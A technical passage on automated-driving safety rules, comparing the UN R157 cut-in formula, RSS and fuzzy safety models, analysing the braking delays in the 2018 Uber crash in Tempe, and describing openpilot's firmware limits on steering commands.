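| 80 km/h | 2.20 s | 49 m |
| 100 km/h | 2.66 s | 74 m |

The formula defines which cut-ins the car must handle without a crash, not when it must brake, and a manufacturer may make the car react earlier. If the other vehicle cuts in with less time than the formula specifies, the R157 paragraph containing the formula does not require the car to avoid the collision. A general clause of R157 still requires the car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another.

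The 0.35 s delay is short. If the deceleration builds up at 12.65 m/s³, a rate R157 uses elsewhere in its model of a human driver, the car needs almost half a second to reach 6 m/s². In the example, this build-up takes up 0.23 s of TTC, leaving about 0.12 s to recognise the vehicle cutting in and send the braking command. With stronger brakes that reach 8 m/s², the braking itself takes up only 0.69 s of the 1.28 s, so 0.58 s remain for everything else.

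### What the conditions leave out

The rule applies only if the intruder keeps a constant speed lower than the ALKS car's. Drivers who squeeze into a gap often brake because the traffic ahead is slow. Suppose the intruder in the example enters at exactly the threshold and brakes gently, at 2 m/s². The ALKS car brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s, as the formula assumes, and hits the intruder with a speed difference of about 27 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would reduce this to about 15 km/h.

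The rule for braking leaders also does not cover a car that cuts in close and then brakes. The exception for cut-ins applies because the car is 14 m ahead, less than the minimum following distance of 26.7 m at 60 km/h.

The intruder's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before lane intrusion. This gives the sensors time to detect the manoeuvre before the 0.35 s begins, but it excludes fast swerves and cars that emerge from behind a truck. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has to move 1.1 m sideways to reach the point of lane intrusion, which takes less than 0.72 s at speeds above about 1.5 m/s.

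The formula has no term for grip either. On a wet road that allows braking at 4 m/s², the ALKS car in the example would need a TTC of 1.74 s, which corresponds to a gap of 19 m. For bad weather, other paragraphs of R157 require the car to adapt its speed to the conditions and to ask the driver to take over if the conditions no longer allow automated driving.

In situations these rules do not cover, the United Nations regulation requires the car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". An annex provides two mathematical models of such a driver as guidance. Simulating a model driver in a given situation shows whether that driver could have prevented a crash. According to the annex, an automated car may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not.

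### A careful driver who only brakes

The annex's first model describes a driver who notices a cut-in once the middle of the other car is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander by that much. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, and the car starts to slow 0.75 s later. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). In the model, a cut-in counts as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 s.

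In the 60 against 20 km/h example, this driver needs a TTC of about 2.2 s when the other car leaves the 0.375 m zone. If that car moves sideways at 1 m/s, it takes about 0.7 s more to reach the point of lane intrusion. The driver can therefore avoid the crash if the TTC at lane intrusion is at least 1.45 s. Under the cut-in formula, the ALKS car must avoid a crash with a TTC of only 1.28 s. The formula is stricter here, even though it assumes weaker brakes, because it assumes a much shorter delay than the driver's.

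### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, developed a model that starts from a safe distance rather than from a TTC. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It asks how far behind a car must be if the worst permitted sequence of events begins now. The leader brakes hard. The follower takes a response time to react and even accelerates during it, and then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe distance is

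d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the follower and the leader, ρ is the response time, *a* is the follower's highest acceleration during that time, *b* is the braking it guarantees and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the leader. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The proof that the follower never hits the leader is by induction. No collision can happen while the distance is safe. When the distance becomes unsafe, the follower has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or more until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. The formula already allows for the worst case in this period, so the cars do not touch, and the same argument applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe.

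Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let regulators choose the values in their formula for safe following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 60 km/h, and the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.75 s, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the cars must start 26.7 m apart, which happens to equal R157's minimum at that speed. If the designers expect the leader to brake at no more than 7 m/s², 20.7 m is enough, but the gap may be 6 m too short if the leader then brakes at 10 m/s².

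Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in such a case and that a follower cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming that the car ahead has unlimited braking would remove the uncertainty, but the follower would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. With the values above, it would need a gap of 146 m (4 s) at 130 km/h, and other drivers would constantly move into that gap.

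RSS is meant only to guarantee that the car does not cause a crash, as long as its assumptions hold. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can still do nothing about another car that steers into it. The proof assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate part of their design.

### Braking in proportion to the risk

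The annex's second model, the fuzzy safety model, has no single point at which braking starts. It calculates two distances from the speed *u* of the ALKS car and the speed *w* of the other vehicle, in metres and metres per second:

safe distance = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 4) − w² / (2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u² / (2 × 6) − w² / (2 × 7)

The model assumes a reaction time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking at 4 m/s², hard braking at 6 m/s², and braking by the other vehicle at up to 7 m/s². It subtracts a margin of 2 m from the gap and compares the result with the two distances. If the result is above the safe distance, the car does not brake. If it is between the two distances, braking rises evenly from zero to 4 m/s² as the gap shrinks.

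A second pair of distances, calculated as if the other vehicle holds its speed, sets when braking rises from 4 to 6 m/s² as a collision gets close. When the car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other vehicle at 20 km/h, gentle braking begins at a gap of 49 m and reaches 4 m/s² at 35 m. If the car has not slowed by then, braking rises above 4 m/s² at 24 m and reaches 6 m/s² at 19 m. The cut-in formula's threshold for the same speeds is 14 m.

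As with partial braking in AEB, a mild response does little harm if the other car stays in its lane. An AEB system that reacted at 49 m would annoy a driver who was about to change lanes, but an ALKS plans the car's movements itself, so it doesn't have to guess what a driver is about to do.

### The four rules in the same traffic

At the Dutch research institute TNO, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran the models on real traffic. They took drone recordings of German motorways and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases of a leader braking at more than 2 m/s². No one had crashed in the recordings, so they simulated each case with ten different time gaps, from 2 s down to 0.2 s. They also turned R157's cut-in formula into a controller that brakes at 6 m/s²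 with a delay of 0.35 s once the TTC falls below the threshold. The share of runs that ended in a collision was:

| Model | Cut-in | Cut-out | Braking leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| R157 cut-in formula | 9.6% | 2.4% | 45.7% |
| Careful driver | 14.9% | 0.8% | 27.0% |
| RSS | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Fuzzy model | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last column shows the effect of ignoring the leader's deceleration. The cut-in formula and the careful driver respond only when TTC is low, which is often too late, whereas RSS and the fuzzy model account in advance for a leader that brakes. The 45.7% is not a crash rate for cars that comply with R157, because the regulation does not apply its cut-in formula to braking leaders and does not let a car follow at 0.2 s. The simulated careful driver reacts after 0.6 s, faster than the driver in R157's annex, so the annex's driver would probably have crashed more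 often.

The results in the cut-in column are closer, partly because some vehicles cutting in hit the side of the ALKS car, which braking may not prevent. However, the TTC fell below 1 s at some point in 62% of cut-in runs with the formula, compared with 4% with RSS.

De Gelder and Op den Camp focused on how testers simplify such scenarios. R157's version of a cut-in describes the vehicle cutting in by its initial speeds and assumes its forward speed stays constant. Adding that vehicle's average acceleration brought the simulated results closer to those from the full recordings. In scenarios where the vehicle ahead brakes, the simplified version missed many of the collisions that occurred with the recorded motion. They recommend requiring anyone who seeks approval to justify the simplification.

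Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) of the German Aerospace Centre compared the same four models in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, using a grid of artificial cut-ins with gaps of up to 60 m and sideways speeds of up to 3 m/s. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the careful driver crashed in 25.5% of cases, the R157 formula in 14.9%, the fuzzy model in 5.6% and RSS in 5.3%. From 70 to 130 km/h, the figures were 26.9%, 20.8%, 11.5% and 10.4%. The grid contains many extreme manoeuvres, so these percentages don't measure how often cars would crash in traffic.

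Both studies find fewer cut-in collisions with the R157 formula than with the careful driver, and fewest with RSS. Their results differ for the fuzzy model, which does much better than the formula on the artificial grid but slightly worse on the recorded cut-ins, so the results depend on the choice of test cases as well as the model. Alms and colleagues conclude that in some cases even a simple real system could do better than R157 requires, and they wonder whether the regulators intended this.

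A regulator's choice of model affects who gets the blame for a crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a program to steer other vehicles into conflicts with a simulated automated car. They then replayed each collision with a model driver in the automated car's place. In city traffic, RSS would have avoided 97.1% of the collisions, the fuzzy model 88.7% and a Japanese version of the careful driver 79.7%. All three would have avoided 73.8% of the collisions, and none would have avoided 2.2%. Whether the remaining 24% count as the automated car's failures depends on the model.

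Other measures of driving safety also disagree with one another. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 safety measures, including TTC, RSS, the fuzzy model and the R157 rule, to the same recordings of ordinary and dangerous driving. On a scale from 0 (two measures never agree) to 1 (they always agree), the average score for a pair was 0.65.

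All the reference drivers in these comparisons respond only by braking. Xiao and colleagues found that their models could avoid a smaller share of collisions at roundabouts (52% to 71%), where vehicles approach from the side and braking helps less. R157, however, allows an ALKS car to swerve into the next lane in an emergency if its sensors cover the front, side and rear and the swerve is at least as safe as braking.

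### Ten seconds to take over

When an ALKS reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a technical failure that affects the system's ability to meet R157, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

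The transition demand starts with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. After 4 s at the latest, it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. Under R157, this manoeuvre may start no earlier than 10 s after the start of the demand.

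The system must give the driver at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure of the ALKS or the vehicle allows it to start at once. The paragraph sets no latest start time.

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 m in the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at that rate, so it stops after 19 s and 524 m. At 60 km/h, it stops after 14 s and 201 m. On a fast motorway, the demand must therefore come more than half a kilometre before a planned event, unless the car slows down in the meantime.

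An unexpected obstacle can leave less time than the ten-second handover period. If the sensors detect fallen cargo 200 m ahead, a car at 130 km/h will reach it in 5.5 s. The system cannot leave this to the driver, and R157 requires it to stop for a blocked lane by itself. The system must also keep driving during the ten seconds, so the handover period works only if the system can still keep the car safe for that long after whatever prompted the handover. R157 therefore makes an exception for severe failures.

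Stopping in a live motorway lane is a poor safe state because the drivers behind may not expect it. Under R157, the car should stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. It normally may not start a lane change in the first 3 s of the stopping manoeuvre, and during lane changes it should aim to keep its sideways acceleration below 1 m/s². At that limit, moving 3.5 m sideways takes at least 3.7 s. A car that must cross three lane widths to reach the shoulder needs over 11 s for the sideways movement alone, so it must brake at well under 4 m/s² or it will stop too soon. Cars limited to 60 km/h need not be able to change lanes and may stop where they are.

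### A deadline for the driver's own signs of life

R157 also requires the system to check that the driver is there to respond, much as a watchdog timer checks that a program is still running. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a transition demand. The car must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available in the last 30 s, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or the use of a control. Otherwise it gives a warning, then issues a transition demand if the driver does not respond within 15 s.

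These periods can run one after another. Suppose a driver faints at 130 km/h just after giving the required signs. The system may take 30 s to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 s and wait another 10 s before it starts to brake. The car stops 64 s after the driver faints, having travelled just over 2 km. The delay is tolerable only because the ALKS keeps driving throughout.

Ten seconds is ample for most drivers. In simulator experiments, people typically have their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds of a request. But the times vary widely, and someone absorbed in a phone or a film tends to take longer than someone watching the road. Participants in an experiment also expect a request sooner or later, which a driver may not after an hour on an uneventful motorway.

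When the handover period is fixed, the slowest drivers matter more than the average. Suppose, using invented figures, that one driver in a hundred needs more than ten seconds to take over and that a fleet issues a million transition demands a year. If every car starts the minimum risk manoeuvre at the earliest permitted moment, cars will begin to stop on motorways 10,000 times a year because the driver was slow. A longer wait would reduce that number, but the car would travel further before stopping.

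Steering can also remain unsteady for some time after a takeover, and a driver who has just looked up does not yet know what the surrounding traffic is doing. Under R157, the system may switch off in response to a transition demand when the driver holds the steering wheel and shows at least one sign of attention, such as looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors. A driver can meet both conditions without having noticed a truck in the next lane.

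To ease the handover, R157 requires the car's screens to stop showing films or other distractions as soon as the demand to take over begins. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and AEB must stay active. The car must not switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because that could leave the driver unsure who is in charge.

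### Systems that need a watching driver

Many cars can control both steering and speed but still require the driver to supervise them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), or R171, covers these driver control assistance systems and took effect on 22 September 2024. The driver is always responsible, so there is no transfer of control and no ten-second period in which the system must drive without the driver's supervision. If the system fails to recognise a stopped car, the driver should already be watching and ready to brake.

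An ALKS usually issues a transition demand because it needs the driver to take over. A system under R171, by contrast, warns a driver who seems to have stopped supervising. It monitors whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond to the warnings, the system brings the car to a complete stop.

R171 acknowledges that drivers can become worse at supervising an assistance system as it improves, because they come to trust a system that rarely makes mistakes. It also notes that driver monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, as the operator of Uber's test car was before the 2018 crash, but it may miss the inattention of a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

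## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a one-second wait before emergency braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 s before the impact. Its software recognised an emergency with 1.2 s left, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

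The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with lidar, radars, cameras and its own driving software. It drove itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). An employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### How action suppression worked

Uber's software normally changed speed and direction gently. It treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. An emergency triggered "action suppression", a one-second period in which the car did not brake for the hazard. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take control. According to the NTSB, the software alerted the operator only after the second was over, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into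 Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an alert at the start.

If the hazard was still there after one second and the operator had not taken over, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

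Taken literally, these rules mean the car would rarely brake hard. An emergency was by definition a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve, and after a one-second wait the car was closer to the obstacle. Braking within the limits could then be enough only if something else had changed, such as a pedestrian moving on, or if the earlier measurement had been wrong. With a real obstacle standing in the road, the sequence would almost always end in an alert and a gentle slowdown.

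Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because it was worried that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed unnecessary braking, so they do not show that false alarms were causing crashes.

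The Volvo also had its own AEB system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In an account based on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Fortune (2018) quotes Uber as saying that switching it off would "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the NTSB's final report, the system was switched off because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting braking commands.

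### Four seconds of changing classifications

The car's recorded data show what the software made of Herzberg as she walked from the central median toward the right-hand lane, where the car was travelling:

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
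| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its previous positions. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It had no default prediction for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing from the person's measured movement if it classified them as a pedestrian for long enough. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and each time it changed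 her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object.

The software could have predicted Herzberg's path from this history. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 s before the impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 s later. The left lane was 4.1 m wide, so she was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s. A straight line through her positions would have led into the car's path. When she entered the left lane, the car was still 74 m away and could have stopped with a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s², which is ordinary braking. This would not have been an emergency under Uber's rules, so action suppression would never have started.

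A tracking system can cause the same kind of delay even if an object's class never changes. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway runs in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the sensor data for more than 0.4 s. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

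At 1.5 s before impact, Uber's software planned to steer right around an object it classified as stationary. By 1.2 s, it predicted that a bicycle would be fully in the car's path, and steering around it was no longer possible. Action suppression then began and lasted exactly one second. With 0.2 s left, the car sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was traveling at 39 mph (63 km/h) on impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 s before the impact and braked 0.7 s after it.

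The timer therefore worked as designed, and a test that simulated an emergency and measured the wait would have found no fault. The prediction that the timer depended on failed, because it came when almost none of the available time was left.

### What the wait and the jerk limit cost

The NTSB does not say what the impact speed would have been if the car had braked 1.2 s before the crash, but the recorded speeds allow an idealised calculation. The car slowed from 43.2 to 39.0 mph in the last 1.2 s because it was approaching a planned right turn, and it covered about 22.3 m in that time. To stop within this distance from 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), it would have had to decelerate at 8.4 m/s² from the first moment. That is more than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but less than the 9.0 m/s² that the car could average on that road, according to the Tempe police.

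The table shows calculated results for several ways of braking over the same 22.3 m. The calculations assume that the brakes respond without delay and that the car is not already slowing down.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops about 1.6 m short |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 mph (28 km/h) |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 23 mph (37 km/h) |
| 7 m/s² at once, after a wait of 0.2 s | 24 mph (39 km/h) |
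| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Recorded in the crash | 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The difference between the impact speeds of 17 and 35 mph comes entirely from the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 s to reach their full 7 m/s², but the car reaches the pedestrian after 1.24 s. A car has about a fifth of its 39 mph kinetic energy at 17 mph and about four fifths at 35 mph. If the build-up starts from the mild deceleration the car already had, the impact speed is still about 30 mph.

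Uber's jerk limit was low for an emergency. In the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the model of a careful human driver increases braking at 12.65 m/s³, two and a half times Uber's limit. A low limit makes mistaken braking gentler, but it slows the build-up of necessary braking by the same amount.

Together, the two limits determined how early the software had to recognise the danger. If a car travelling at 43 mph builds up braking at 5 m/s³ and then holds 7 m/s², it needs almost 40 m to stop, so it must start braking at a time to collision of about 2.05 s. If it could brake at 7 m/s² immediately, 1.4 s would be enough. At 2.05 s, the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane.

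Removing only the one-second wait would have changed little. At 1.2 s before impact, the software calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, so without the wait it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The alert would have come a second earlier, at about the time the operator looked up anyway. Allowing hard braking only after the wait would also have changed little, because only about 3.5 m remained, and braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 37 mph. To make a substantial difference, Uber had to remove the wait, allow hard braking in unavoidable collisions and raise the jerk limit.

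The calculation also treats Herzberg as standing still. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by more than 0.4 s, in which time she would have walked about three quarters of a metre further. The car might then have missed her or only clipped the bicycle.

This effect explains most of the good results in a Volvo simulation of how the car's original AEB system would have responded. In 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction, the system warned the driver 2.5 s before the impact and began to brake 1.4 s before it. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and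 a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 s after the Volvo system would have braked, but it then waited for a second.

### The operator and the probable cause

Action suppression relied on the operator to act during the one-second wait. Drivers in simulators typically need more than a second to take the wheel after a request, and Uber's software made no request until the wait was over, so the design could work only if the operator had already noticed the hazard.

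The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. Camera footage shows that while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began about 6 s before the impact and lasted about 5 s. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving software, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time.

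The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond. The road became straight 3.9 s before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 s of that point could have stopped in time. This figure is cautious because it reserves the full 2.1 s that the car takes to stop. The car needs only about 21 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 s without braking, so the driver had most of a second more.

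The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department.

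The NTSB did not name action suppression in its probable cause, but it found separately that testing on public roads was more dangerous because the car was designed not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. It was less critical of the wait itself, writing that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected that Uber had removed other protections at the same time. The company had switched off Volvo's AEB, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

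Uber also had reason to doubt that its operators were always watching the road. It seldom reviewed footage from the cameras facing them, yet it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and it probably missed others. Giving an operator one second to take over was therefore a weak safeguard even before the crash.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) and with two people in each car. By then it had shortened action suppression to less than a second as a trial, and then removed it. The car braked hard even when this could only make a collision less severe, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. The software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians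 crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic emergency braking could stay on.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber said that these changes had not led to more false alarms or more unnecessary hard braking. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from the company itself and from one short loop at low speed. Uber's original concern was about cars that drove at up to 45 mph. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 29 m to stop. At 25 mph it needs only 9 m, so the sensors get a much closer view of an obstacle before the software has to decide.

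Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version classified Herzberg correctly at 88 m, 4.5 s before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the road. It began to brake more than 4 s before the impact and would have prevented the crash.

The result supports the changes to classification and prediction, though one would expect a company to fix a failure it has just studied in detail. It provides no evidence about removing action suppression or raising the jerk limit. With 4 s left, the car was more than 75 m away and needed to brake at only about 2.6 m/s², so the old emergency rules would not have applied either.

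### When a confirmation delay is worth its cost

A short delay before braking can prevent false activations, because many sensor errors last for only one or two readings. But the car must then brake harder, especially when little time is left. If a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a stationary obstacle 4 s ahead, waiting one second raises the deceleration needed to stop from 2.5 to 3.3 m/s², an increase passengers would hardly notice. If it detects the obstacle only 2 s ahead, the same wait raises the required deceleration from 5 to 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

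Uber applied its wait only in emergencies, when a delay does the most harm. This made some sense because a false alarm is most harmful when it makes the car brake hard. A designer who fears false alarms will therefore want the most confirmation when there is the least time for it. Shortening the wait helps, but in the Tempe calculation even a 0.2 s wait raises the impact speed from 17 to 24 mph.

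Counting sensor readings is a more natural way to set the delay than choosing a round number of seconds. *Zhuyi* (Hsiao, Hari and colleagues, 2022), a model that calculates how often a self-driving car must process its camera images, includes the time needed to confirm an object in the car's reaction time and assumes that this takes five images. Five images take 0.17 s at 30 images per second and 1 s, the length of Uber's wait, at five images per second. A car that processes fewer images per second to save computing power therefore confirms hazards more slowly, unless its designers lower the number of images required.

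The delay can also depend on how close the object is. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent braking monitor that uses its own lidar to scan the strip of road the car's body will pass over. An object in this strip normally has to appear in several consecutive scans before the monitor brakes. If the object is already close and blocks enough of the strip, the monitor brakes immediately. A single false reading at close range can then stop the car, but the monitor does not use its last half second for confirmation.

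Another way to save time is to confirm a detection with a different sensor. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the software checks only the part of the camera image where radar has detected an object. This took 0.12 ms on average over almost 50,000 images. That figure excludes the wait for the next image and doesn't measure how often the check is right. The system brakes only for objects between 3 and 25 m away. Uber's car would have covered 25 m in 1.3 s, so the system could have started braking only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

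A car can also brake gently while it waits for confirmation, as AEB systems with a partial braking stage do. If Uber's car had braked at 3 m/s² during the one-second wait and at 7 m/s² afterwards, it would have hit Herzberg at about 32 mph instead of 39. The improvement is modest because partial braking needs time to take effect and the software recognised the danger late.

There had been ample time for confirmation before that. The lidar tracked something in the road for four seconds before the emergency began, although the software could not identify it. To brake, the car needed only to detect that a solid object was moving into its path. Pan and colleagues' monitor works on this principle and does not need to identify the object. In Tempe, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane 1.5 s before the impact, when the car was about 28 m away. Braking at once at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car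 in a little over 27 m.

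## openpilot: rate limits around a learned driving model

openpilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from the American company Comma. It steers, accelerates and brakes in more than 300 models of ordinary car while the driver supervises. A neural network decides where the car should go, and nobody has shown that its decisions are always right. A separate processor makes the final check, whereas Uber's driving software limited its own braking. This processor only makes sure that a wrong decision takes effect slowly enough for the driver to correct it.

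### The network and the processor that checks it

A device behind the windscreen holds the cameras and the computer that runs the neural network. It connects to the CAN bus, the wiring that carries messages between the car's computers, and replaces the messages from the factory lane keeping and cruise control with its own. Every message it sends first passes through the panda, a microcontroller that runs the safety firmware.

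Comma has moved more and more of the driving software into the network. In earlier versions, the network predicted the path a human would drive, and a hand-coded optimiser calculated how the car could reach it. Comma's release notes *openpilot 0.10* (2025) report that the company removed the optimiser, so the network itself now plans the path from the car's current position. For *openpilot 0.11* (2026), Comma trained the driving network entirely in a simulator, itself a neural network trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving video.

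Comma can make such changes without rewriting the firmware, which is the economic advantage of putting a simple monitor around a learned controller. Its blog post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* tells developers that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network" and invites them to experiment with models and tuning as long as they leave the panda's code and the driver monitoring alone. The claim is true of functional safety in the narrow sense, but the car still depends on the network to stay in its lane.

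Comma's documentation page *Safety* gives two main design requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. The firmware enforces both by checking messages, without using camera images or other information about the road.

### What the firmware checks

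The panda sends nothing to the car after powering up until openpilot selects a safety mode for the make of car, according to the description of Comma's code library *opendbc*. Release versions of the firmware disable the mode that lets all messages through.

The firmware also blocks any command to steer or accelerate unless a variable called "controls_allowed" is true. The variable becomes true when the driver switches on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or brakes. It becomes false too if the car's own messages stop arriving, because the firmware can then no longer detect braking.

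For cars that accept a steering torque, the firmware checks the size of each command and how far it differs from the previous one. openpilot's code contains these values for two makes:

| | General Motors | Toyota |
|---|---|---|
| Largest torque command | 300 units (3 Nm) | 1,500 units |
| Commands per second | 33 | 100 |
| Largest increase per command | 10 units | 15 units |
| Time from zero to full torque | 0.9 s | 1.0 s |
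| Largest decrease per command | 15 units | 25 units |
| Time from full torque to zero | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |

Some Toyotas have a smaller upward step of 10 units and need 1.5 s to reach full torque. The limits let torque fall faster than it rises because reducing torque is usually safer. On Toyotas, the commanded torque also cannot exceed the steering motor's reported torque by more than 350 units.

A step limit restricts the change in torque per second only if messages arrive at the expected frequency. A faulty program that sent Toyota commands at 1,000 per second could reach full torque in a tenth of a second without exceeding the step limit. The firmware therefore also limits the total change within a quarter of a second.

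When a driver turns the wheel against openpilot, the torque openpilot may apply decreases. With the values used for General Motors cars, the permitted torque starts to fall when the driver resists with more than 0.65 Nm, and it reaches zero at 1.4 Nm. The command must then fall toward zero step by step. In 2018, Comma said it wanted drivers to need less than 3 Nm of extra torque to correct the steering.

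The driving computer applies the same limits by trimming each command to the nearest permitted value before sending it. If a command still exceeds a limit when it reaches the panda, the firmware blocks it and requires the next one to start again from near zero. A bug that bypassed the trimming would therefore interrupt steering assistance instead of causing the wheel to jerk.

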